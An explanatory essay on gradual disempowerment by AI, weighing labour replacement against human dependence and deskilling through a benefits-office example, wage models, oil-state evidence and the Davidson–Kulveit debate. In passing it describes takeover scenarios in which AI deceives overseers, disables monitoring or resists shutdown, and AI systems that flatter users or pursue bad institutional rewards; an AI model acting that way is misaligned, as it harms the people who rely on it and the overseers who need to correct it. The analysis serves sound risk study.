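# Labour Replacement or Loss of Agency: Which Is the Main Danger from Capable AI?

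## Two ways people could lose control of their future to AI

Gradual disempowerment is a slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, without an AI takeover. There are two explanations of how it might happen, which writers often treat as one. In the first, AI does the work that people do now, and employers and governments that no longer need people gradually stop serving them. In the second, people keep their work and their rights but let AI make their judgments and decisions, until they cannot easily take back control of them.

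Suppose a benefits office employs forty caseworkers, who decide which applicants qualify for disability payments. The ministry that runs the office buys an AI system that reads the medical records, applies the rules and writes the decision letters. The system is faster and cheaper than the staff and makes fewer mistakes, so the ministry closes the office and lets all forty go. They lose their wages and the leverage they had over the ministry. It could not pay claims without them, so it had to listen when they threatened to strike, complained that a new rule was cruel, or refused to apply one they thought illegal.

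Now suppose the ministry buys the same system and dismisses nobody. The system attaches a recommendation to each file, and a caseworker either approves it with one click or overrules it by writing a page of reasons. The system is usually right. After five years the staff agree with nearly everything it recommends, the newest recruits have never assessed a claim from scratch, and when the system goes down for a week the office makes no decisions. The forty caseworkers still have their contracts, their union and the legal authority to decide claims, but they rarely use that authority.

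### The emptied office and the rubber-stamp office

The *replacement account* is the view that the main danger is AI doing the work people do, so that institutions no longer need people. Its model is the emptied office. The dismissed caseworkers have lost *participation*, which means people's actual part in producing, deciding and overseeing, as opposed to their formal right to do so. They no longer have any part in running the ministry, though they can still vote for or against the government that runs it.

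This argument distinguishes two reasons that institutions serve people. Sometimes people steer an institution on purpose, with votes or purchases, which makes its alignment with their interests *explicit*. Sometimes the institution serves them because it needs their work and cooperation, which makes its alignment *implicit*. Closing the office removes the implicit alignment but leaves the explicit alignment formally untouched. If offices closed this way across a whole economy, the effect should appear in the *labour share*, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software.

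When AI replaces the caseworkers in a government office, somebody still sets the rules for the AI system. If a minister and a few owners of AI companies end up directing everything while everyone else loses their say, the result is *power concentration*. Under gradual disempowerment, even the minister can lose control, handing over more and more decisions to AI because rivals who do so win the budget, the market or the election. The caseworkers may not notice much difference between the two, but a minister who holds real power can still change course, whereas under gradual disempowerment there may be nobody who can.

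The *dependence account* is the view that the main danger is people ceasing to judge, decide and take part because AI makes it easy to stop, whether or not they lose their jobs. Its model is the rubber-stamp office. On this view, people lose *agency*, the ability of a person or group to form its own judgements, act on them and change course.

It begins with *delegation*, which means giving a task or decision to an AI system, with or without checking the result. Delegation doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's agency. A caseworker who lets software add up an applicant's income keeps the agency she needs if she would still notice an absurd total. *Dependence* is the state in which doing without AI has become very difficult or impossible, as the office staff discovered during the week-long outage. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it. The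 older caseworkers are out of practice, and the recruits never learned the skills.

Both worries extend beyond hypothetical offices. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. They argue that repeated requests to approve an AI agent's actions may make users less attentive, and that long automation may weaken the skills people need to supervise such agents.

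Three more terms, all easy to misread, come from research on how individuals use AI. *Situational disempowerment* means that a person's beliefs become inaccurate, her value judgements become inauthentic (not really her own), or her actions conflict with her values. An example is a caseworker who signs a refusal she would have thought unjust if she had read the file. But her case involves one person and one decision, and a further argument is needed to show that many such cases would lead a society to lose its influence over the state.

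The other two terms are *automation*, which in studies of AI use means that the AI completes a task for the user, and *augmentation*, which means that the user and the AI work on it together. By that definition, the rubber-stamp office is thoroughly automated even though it has lost no jobs. So a rise in automation in the usage data is not by itself evidence that AI is replacing workers.

### Three questions inside "main danger"

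People who argue about which of these is the main danger may be arguing about cause, about timing or about severity.

One way to test which process causes the loss of control is to imagine removing one and see whether the loss still happens. Suppose the law forbids the ministry to dismiss any caseworker, but the rubber-stamping continues. If the public still loses its influence over who receives benefits, dependence is enough by itself. Now suppose every caseworker stays skilled by assessing practice files each month without help, but the ministry dismisses them anyway because the system is cheaper. Then replacement can happen without dependence. The test is harder to apply in real offices because the processes reinforce each other. Staff who only click "approve" are easy to dismiss, and once they have gone, nobody is left who remembers how to assess a claim.

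There is some reason to expect dependence to show up before replacement. The ministry can reduce caseworkers to approving the system's decisions if the system is usually right and the procedure makes disagreement tedious. Replacing the caseworkers requires a system that can run without them, and probably a change in the law. Even if dependence comes first, it could stay mild, so the timing is no reason to think it does more damage.

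Severity covers how bad the outcome is and how hard it is to reverse. A ministry that dismissed its caseworkers could hire and train new ones, but it has little motive to because it gets along without them. A ministry whose forty staff only rubber-stamp decisions might badly want them to start deciding again, but find that they no longer can. The main obstacle to reversal is motive in the first case and ability in the second. Which is harder to overcome is partly an empirical question about how fast people relearn skills and what makes governments act against their own convenience.

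Someone could consistently believe that dependence will come first, that replacement will cause most of the loss of political influence, and that the worst outcome requires both. This person could call either one "the main danger".

### Why neither office is an AI takeover

In a takeover, an AI system works against the people who are supposed to control it by deceiving them, disabling their monitoring or resisting being shut down. Nothing like this happens in either office, where the system handles benefit claims as the ministry asked.

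Researchers often call these two kinds of loss *active* and *passive*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of AI risks that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, used "active" for scenarios in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive scenarios, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop overseeing systems because they trust them and nobody requires oversight. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, also distinguishes a quick, overt takeover from a loss of control that develops as threats and vulnerabilities accumulate. It gives gradual disempowerment as an example of a loss that could take years.

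Both accounts describe a slow process that doesn't require a hostile machine. The term "passive loss of control" describes the rubber-stamp office almost exactly, but it fits the emptied office less well. The minister there might inspect every decision and find that the system obeys to the letter, yet the caseworkers have still lost their influence over the minister. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped write the paper that named gradual disempowerment, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025) that even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' goals, wider economic and political forces could still leave humans without control of the future. His personal estimate of the chance of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, was very high, at 70–80% by 2100.

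The usual safety checks, such as testing a system for deception, would therefore miss both problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for severe loss of control of the active kind: a system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. The problem in each office can arise without the harmful propensity, and the only capability it requires is competence at benefit claims.

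Most research has still focused on the active kind, according to the 2025 edition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) limits its analysis to active and unintentional scenarios. It describes the passive kind only briefly, but it notes that people delegate under competitive pressure as well as out of trust, which matters for the replacement account. A ministry that distrusted its AI system, for example, might still use it to save money.

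### A short history of the idea

In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), humanity lives underground inside a giant machine that supplies everything people need. Nobody has to work, and nobody understands the whole machine any more, so when it starts to fail no one can mend it. The characters are both unnecessary and helpless, and readers can't tell from the story which condition did the harm.

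Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), treated the two worries separately in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He compared the automatic machine to slave labour and warned that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its economic conditions, which is a concern about wages. He also warned against letting a machine decide our conduct before we have examined the principles on which it acts, a danger that would remain even if people's wages were safe.

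The takeover story dominated later debate about AI risk, but Paul Christiano challenged it in *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), thought that a malicious system catching its creators by surprise was probably the wrong picture. The first part of his alternative is a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. The second part ends in sudden breakdown and is closer to a takeover.

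Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and five coauthors introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argues that economies, states and cultures have served people only because they needed people to take part, and that AI could end that need. This is the fullest version of the replacement account. It covers far more than paid employment, since the paper argues that machines may also become more competitive at decision-making, art and even companionship. The paper also says that AI replaces human "labor and cognition", and its inclusion of cognition means that it supports the dependence account as well.

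### How the International AI Safety Report 2026 divides the subject

The 2026 edition of the safety report came out on 3 February, with guidance from more than 100 experts (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). Its categories matter because it is written for policymakers. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, and they list labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy as separate topics in this category. They place loss of control under malfunctions and cover only the active kind there. A footnote in that section explains that the section on autonomy partly discusses scenarios similar to passive loss of control.

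The section on autonomy is close to the dependence account. Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as a capacity for self-rule and divide it into authenticity (having one's own values) and agency, with competence supporting both. They use "agency" more narrowly than the sense above, to mean the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. Forming one's own judgement falls under authenticity and competence. They describe as "highly speculative" the possibility that many individual losses could add up to harm across economic and political systems.

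The report's division into sections fits the replacement account less well. The labour section covers employment, wages, skills and inequality, including a possible shift of earnings from workers to owners of capital. It does not discuss what happens to people's political influence when institutions can do without their work. The report's writing group knew of this question, since it included Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who both cowrote the 2025 paper. The division suits a survey of evidence, because economists measure jobs and psychologists measure judgement. The step from lost work to lost influence falls outside both fields, so the report has no section on it.

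### Arrival in the news

The wider public heard about the fast version of AI catastrophe before the slow one. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put numbers on the risk of human extinction. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) introduced the slow version, gradual disempowerment, on 19 October.

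Other outlets picked up the subject the next day and described different dangers. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, wrote for the technology site Futurism about people who let AI plan and think for them. He treated the mass replacement of workers as "a more extreme imagining" of the scenario, which could do harm without going that far. EconoTimes opened with workers' bargaining power and citizens' influence, which would have left readers more worried about AI replacing people. It also noted that the 2025 paper by Kulveit and his coauthors, on which both articles drew, offers a scenario without a probability or timetable.

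## Why human labour has given people influence

When the ministry closes its benefits office, it saves forty salaries and loses a reason to listen to forty people. The replacement account holds that the same could happen to a whole population. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the full-length version of the paper that introduced the term, build their case on six claims. Reworded as premises, they are:

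1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments, and these systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. They stay aligned explicitly, because people steer them, and implicitly, because they need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of alignment weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
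4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads. A company can turn profits into political influence, for example, and then use that influence to change the rules in its favour.
6. If enough systems drift together, people will probably end up disempowered, meaning unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. At the extreme, they might be unable to feed themselves.

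The argument depends most on the third premise. Nobody has yet seen a modern economy or state lose its need for people, so the support for this premise has to come from a mechanism and some partial comparisons. The sixth is the easiest to dispute, because people's influence might shrink and then settle at a lower level. The fourth describes a separate danger that doesn't require anyone to lose a job. If the ministry already rewards the office for spending less, an AI system might refuse claims on grounds that no caseworker would have thought of or been willing to use.

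### Did institutions serve people to begin with?

Some readers will reject the first premise. Its standard, "fairly aligned", is vague, and Kulveit and colleagues loosen it in a footnote, claiming only that some mechanisms now maintain "some degree of alignment" between these systems and people.

The best-known evidence against even a modest version of the claim comes from the United States. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the influence of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income (their stand-in for economic elites) and organised interest groups. Support from middle-income people seemed to matter when considered alone, but it had almost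 no effect in a statistical model that included all three groups. The other two groups still had considerable influence in that model.

Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard for any such model to separate their influence. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that, with opinions so close, middle-income people would get much the same policies even if the government listened only to the rich. Gilens answered that such "democracy by coincidence" is a poor substitute for having a say in policy.

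If Gilens is right, the first premise needs rewording, but the replacement account may become stronger. Americans on ordinary incomes still get roads, schools and pensions. If their votes do little to explain this, one possible explanation is that the people with influence need their labour. That arrangement would last only as long as the two groups' interests coincide.

A more damaging objection is that the public's ability to notice when institutions drift and correct them, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken, may already have been declining. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, the share of US adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Literacy is a rough proxy for civic competence, and these figures cover one country over six years. Still, a society that is already bad at correcting its institutions has less time to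 react than the six premises suggest.

### Steering an institution and being needed by it

Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee, although the farmers, shippers and baristas who provide it mostly don't know or care who drinks it. They work for money, and the customer can pay them because she does work that somebody else wants. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to illustrate implicit alignment, in which an economy serves people without anyone instructing it to. They think this matters more than explicit alignment.

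Boycotts, strikes and charitable donations are deliberate attempts to steer the economy, but they are small compared with the everyday earning and spending of millions of people who aren't trying to steer anything. More importantly, many deliberate methods work because people's labour is needed. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. A boycott requires customers with money, which most of them earn by working. Even a government that loses an election leaves office partly because its officials and soldiers might stop obeying if it stayed.

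Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to culture. A harmful ideology has always needed living followers to spread it, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out along with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas among themselves.

But being needed has never been enough by itself to give people influence. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the labour of enslaved people, who had almost no say over anything. Workers gain influence when they can withhold their work, which depends on the law, how well they are organised and whether they have somewhere else to go. The second premise is therefore safest as the claim that being needed has been necessary for most people's influence, but not sufficient. The replacement account requires only this weaker claim, because people lose their influence if they lose any one of the conditions necessary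 for it.

### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Looms, tractors and computers all replaced workers, and people found other jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain why AI might be different. Each earlier wave of automation left large areas of work that only people could do, but if AI approaches general human ability, there may be none left. They acknowledge that some economists see AI as merely the latest wave, and they show that governments could in principle compensate the losers. They set aside the politics of doing so, which is the focus of the replacement account.

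*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the most detailed picture of the transition. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can. Korinek and Suh divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. As technology improves, machines can perform tasks that need more computation. The tasks complement each other, so the economy's output depends heavily on whatever is in short supply. For example, a machine may write decision letters quickly, but a letter is no use until somebody has assessed the claim.

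Suppose machines can do a share Φ of the tasks in an economy with K units of machinery and L units of labour. While labour is scarce, people do only the tasks that machines can't, so each automated task gets K/Φ units of machinery and each remaining task gets L/(1−Φ) units of labour. Further automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Labour stops being scarce at Φ = K/(K+L), when each remaining task gets as many units of labour as each automated task gets of machinery. From then on, a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of machinery.

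In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much machinery as labour, and the tasks are strong complements (the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can stand in for another, is 0.2). Their wage formula then gives these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Machinery per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Wage (no automation = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
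| 0% | – | 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 82% | 12.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 87% | 11.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| 91% | 11 | 11 | 1.0 |

In the model, wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level, then fall by about 85% while 9% of tasks can still be done only by people. When machines can do 80% of tasks, automation has greatly raised workers' pay. This makes the replacement account hard to test, because the model predicts rising wages for most of the transition.

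The table holds the amount of machinery fixed. In practice, automation makes machinery more profitable, so people build more of it, which makes labour scarce again and pushes wages back up. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there is an endless supply of ever harder tasks, either process can outpace the other. With the values in their simulations, wages keep rising as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse if the rate is higher. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, as the brain's finite computing capacity suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save.

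They simulated four futures:

- In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages grow together at about 2%.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of stubborn tasks. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year nine, once there is enough machinery to make workers scarce again.

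Kulveit and colleagues based their chart of the future economy on the scenarios with full automation, so they assume that there is a hardest human task. Someone who expects some tasks to keep resisting automation could accept the whole model and still expect most people to remain needed. Society could also keep people needed by reserving certain jobs for them. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that with enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything.

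### How the price of an AI system caps a wage

Wages can collapse without falling to zero. Suppose a caseworker earns $40,000 a year, and an AI system could do the same work with 20,000 hours of computing a year at $3 an hour, or $60,000. She keeps her job because she is cheaper, but no employer would pay anyone more than $60,000 to do it. Better software then halves the computing time, so the AI system would cost only $30,000 a year. She must take a $10,000 pay cut or leave, although she is as good at the work as before. If the computing needed eventually settles at 8,000 hours a year and its price at $2.50 an hour, nobody will pay her more than $20,000.

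Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that in the long run, wages in general will be limited to the value of the computing power that a worker saves. That limit stays above zero because computing power always has other uses. But the economy grows as people add computers, while the amount of computing a worker can save stays fixed, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. For example, if a million people each earn $20,000, their combined wages of $20 billion are half the income of a $40 billion economy, but only 0.5% of a $4 trillion one.

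Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it, provided that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because the starting points differ. Restrepo's "before" is an economy with no computing at all, whereas Korinek and Suh begin with machines already able to do about 61% of tasks. With their values, the wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5, which is also what workers would earn in their model with no automation. Restrepo's result therefore offers little reassurance, since workers could lose almost two-thirds of their present pay and still be no worse off than in a world without machines.

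Labour's share of income matters more for political influence than the wage does. Restrepo points out that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". The caseworker in the $4 trillion economy might live comfortably on her $20,000, since many goods could be cheap. But a year-long strike by her and everyone else would cost the country only 0.5% of its income. This leaves open whether property, taxes or votes could make up for the lost leverage.

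### Taxes, soldiers and obedience

Governments need people for more than their output. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whose *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) traces how European rulers equipped themselves for war. Rulers needed money and recruits, and the people who could supply them could also hide, resist or rebel. So rulers bargained, and over time these bargains gave subjects claims on the state, including representation.

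A modern state still depends on its citizens for tax revenue. It also depends on police and soldiers, who may refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government, so a ruler can't treat them or their families too badly. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. The state also relies on most people paying their taxes and obeying the law without anyone forcing them. Officials use their own judgement in applying the law, as the caseworkers did when they refused to apply a rule they thought illegal.

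AI could weaken each of these sources of influence. If AI companies earn most of the profits, a government can raise revenue by taxing them and has less reason to invest in its people's skills. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the need for soldiers and police, who might refuse orders, and could make protests easier to prevent. An AI system that assesses benefit claims will apply an unjust rule unless someone has designed it not to.

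Duvenaud told Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks that democracy spread because countries that educated and empowered their citizens had better armies and more productive economies. This is partly right, but states often had less admirable reasons for educating people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support the view that states built schools because they depended on their citizens. Her research traces many early public school systems to governments that feared unrest and provided schooling because they needed obedient subjects.

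In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) give a political explanation of why "powerful actors", meaning states, corporations and large bureaucracies, care about ordinary people. They argue that people offer a return on investment, through taxes or profits, and can affect whether those in charge keep their positions. A government that taxes engineers has a reason to fund engineering schools. Technology companies gave programmers free meals and laundry because programmers were scarce and could leave. Once AI does the work, neither investment brings a return, so the powerful lose their incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse".

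A common reply is that some jobs will survive because customers want a human being. Most parents, for instance, would rather have a person teach their children. Drago and Laine answer that the demand for teachers won't help if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools. This answer works well for governments that fund schools to produce future taxpayers, but less well for those that fund them because voters insist. Drago and Laine also attribute states' better treatment of people to the moral ideas of the Enlightenment and the growth of wealth and technology. AI should increase wealth, and they expect its effect on moral ideas to be complicated. So their conclusion depends on incentives having caused much of the improvement, which they assert more than show.

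### Does oil weaken democracy?

Some governments already rely on revenue that their citizens don't earn. Political scientists call them *rentier states* because they collect rents, usually from oil, instead of relying on taxes. According to Drago and Laine, oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and Drago and Laine suggest watching for that share to approach oil-state levels as AI profits grow.

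Oil wealth has left some populations much better off than others. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar oil and gas income per person, just over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed desperately poor. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, overlook this variety when they state that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what rulers think they must do to stay in power. On that view, people can still get hospitals if the ruler fears them, even when the treasury doesn't need them. The public would therefore keep some leverage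 after its labour lost its value, unless AI also made rebellion hopeless.

Researchers have long disputed whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. Such comparisons don't prove that oil is the cause, because oil countries may differ from others in ways that made them autocratic anyway, and a bad government may rely on oil because it has stifled other industries.

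Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following each country over time, with data going back to 1800. They found no systematic tendency for a country to become less democratic as its resource income rose. They also looked closely at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and judged that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

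Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected on two grounds. First, many of the 53 countries became more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further towards democracy. Second, most of the two centuries of data could not be used to test oil's effect, because no country produced even $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to change around 1980, they found no effect before then and a strong one afterwards. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often, or five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person are counted as oil producers.

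They explain the timing by noting that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized the oil industry or forced better terms on it. Oil became a political problem once the money reached the state. This supports the replacement account's claim about revenue but limits the comparison with AI. A government that owns AI companies or taxes them heavily would resemble an oil state after 1980. One that lets them keep their profits, or can't stop them from moving the profits abroad, would be closer to an oil state in 1950, when the government still had to find its revenue elsewhere.

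Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, whereas AI could replace those people too, and it won't run out. They may be right, but the oil evidence is mainly about autocracies that stayed autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The replacement account must also show that established democracies would lose what they already have, and the oil states offer little evidence on that.

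## Whether people without wages could keep control through property and votes

A caseworker who loses her job to an AI system still has a vote, and her pension fund may own shares in the company that sells the system. If AI makes the economy richer, she could end up with more money than before. Showing that nobody needs her work therefore isn't enough to show that she would lose control of her future.

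### An income that depends on politics

Suppose an economy's income is 100 units a year. Workers earn 60, and a small group of owners gets the other 40 in profits, rent and interest. AI then raises the total to 1,000 but lowers wages to 50, which leaves 950 for the owners. The government taxes half of that and shares the revenue equally among all households. Because there are so few owners, almost all the revenue goes to working households.

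| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, if the payments stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Payments to working households | 0 | 475 | 0 |
| Working households' income | 60 | 525 | 50 |
| Owners' income after tax | 40 | 475 | 950 |

While the payments last, working households are nearly nine times richer than they were, but 90% of their income depends on a political decision. When wages were 60% of the economy, workers could have defended such a decision by striking. Now a year without their work would reduce national income by about 5%, while the owners could double their own income by getting the tax abolished.

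Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people live as well as before or better, but have little influence over the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet even their basic needs, however rich the economy is. The households receiving payments are relatively disempowered. If the payments stopped, they would be a sixth poorer than before AI, which would be painful but would not make them destitute. Absolute disempowerment would require a further change, such as another fall in wages or a steep rise in the price of necessities.

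Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks people could live for a long time in something like luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes when that economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. One family's acre might then support computers running millions of simulated minds, and the rest of society might start to consider the family selfish for living on it.

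### Davidson's objection: somebody owns the machines

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the most detailed challenge to this picture. Davidson accepts that wages will disappear, but he denies that AI would therefore take all economic power away from people.

His argument covers three cases. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have very capable AI invest the money for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition should push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers and run more copies, and the systems would then have nothing left to save. If they still earned more than their running costs, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

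Davidson applies similar reasoning to culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will decide what sells. Those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and others will copy people who are flourishing. He doesn't regard this argument as conclusive.

Davidson agrees that a state which no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to serve them, but somebody still runs that state. He doesn't see why the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost power themselves. They could ask truthful AI advisers where the competition was heading, and there are few enough of them to make a deal.

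He concludes that the likely result is power concentration, unless AI is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals other than those of the people it works for. His guess is that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. (He also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a good thing, and that a slow process leaves time to respond.)

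This is little comfort to the caseworker. Davidson acknowledges that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he concedes most of what she has to fear and disputes only whether anyone is left in charge. That dispute still matters because the remedy is to spread ownership and restrain officials if a few people hold the power, but if nobody does, even the most powerful people need help regaining control.

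### Can owners stay in charge of what they own?

The economist Tyler Cowen also doubted that people would lose power over machines they own. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) replied that ownership won't mean control for long. An owner who insists on approving each decision will lose to a rival who tells an AI system to make as much money as possible and leaves it alone. Mowshowitz expects that companies, governments and individuals will all face this choice, and that the AIs they own will eventually control them.

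However, shareholders already know little about what their companies do from day to day and still receive the profits and spend them as they like. An owner could likewise let AI run the business and keep the returns.

Kulveit, replying to Davidson, pointed out that money can belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors were collecting customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had a real say in how to use the money, but the present king has almost none. Kulveit thinks institutions work this way more often than people realise, and that the person nominally in charge is often more of a servant to the institution. He argues that if a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, its leaders will end up rubber-stamping decisions, and that if the systems serve the president personally, the country has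 become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why leaders in the first situation wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals.

Much depends on whether people can stay in charge through a one-off expense or only by accepting slower growth every year. Suppose two companies start at equal size and grow by 20% a year. If one first spends a tenth of its value on making its AI systems trustworthy, it will always have about 47% of their combined wealth. But if human oversight instead slows its growth to 18% a year, its share falls to 30% after fifty years and 16% after a hundred. Nobody knows which case is more realistic. Davidson's argument holds only if the expense is one-off or a deal restrains the faster company.

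One of the paper's coauthors described to Davidson how leaders might knowingly give up power. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system take over afterwards. Once some rulers took that bargain, others would have to follow or fall behind. Davidson replied that this scenario involves misalignment, since an aligned system would go on representing the ruler's interests. The coauthor disagreed, saying that the world can force trade-offs on people, who then put selfish, short-term goals first. Their disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. The claim that everyone could lose power without misalignment is much easier to defend if an aligned system only has to do what its user asks.

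Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In one version, AI companies know how to build truthful systems but find that customers prefer flattery and that truthful systems make the companies look bad. So they stop selling truthful systems and come to believe their own excuses, and nobody gets a clear warning. He found this more persuasive than he had expected, but still unlikely, because the companies' own staff would have strong reasons to want truthful AI. His objection holds up fairly well for the very top of society, since the replies describe ways rulers could lose control but don't show that these are likely.

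### What happened to kings and landowners

Duvenaud answers the ownership objection with historical examples. He told Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the huge new source of wealth that emerged. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. He thinks a small group of people who legally own a vast machine economy, but neither produce anything nor understand it, might find that nobody respects their property rights. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever.

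The landowners did better than this suggests. Many profited from coal under their land and from towns that spread onto it. According to the historian W. D. Rubinstein, landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880. Their decline took more than a century, and it was other people, industrialists and financiers, who overtook them.

A critic in the discussion of Davidson's essay pointed out that Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, that James II lost his throne, and that later British kings had Louis XVI's execution to consider. On that reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a series of violent takeovers than gradual disempowerment.

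Charles I had to summon Parliament because he needed money to pay for an army. Kings lost power to people whose taxes and soldiers they depended on, and the replacement account expects AI to end that dependence. A ruler whose machines supplied both revenue and military force would be harder to remove than any Stuart king. The example therefore supports the fear that ordinary people will lose their leverage, but it also suggests that the few at the top could keep theirs.

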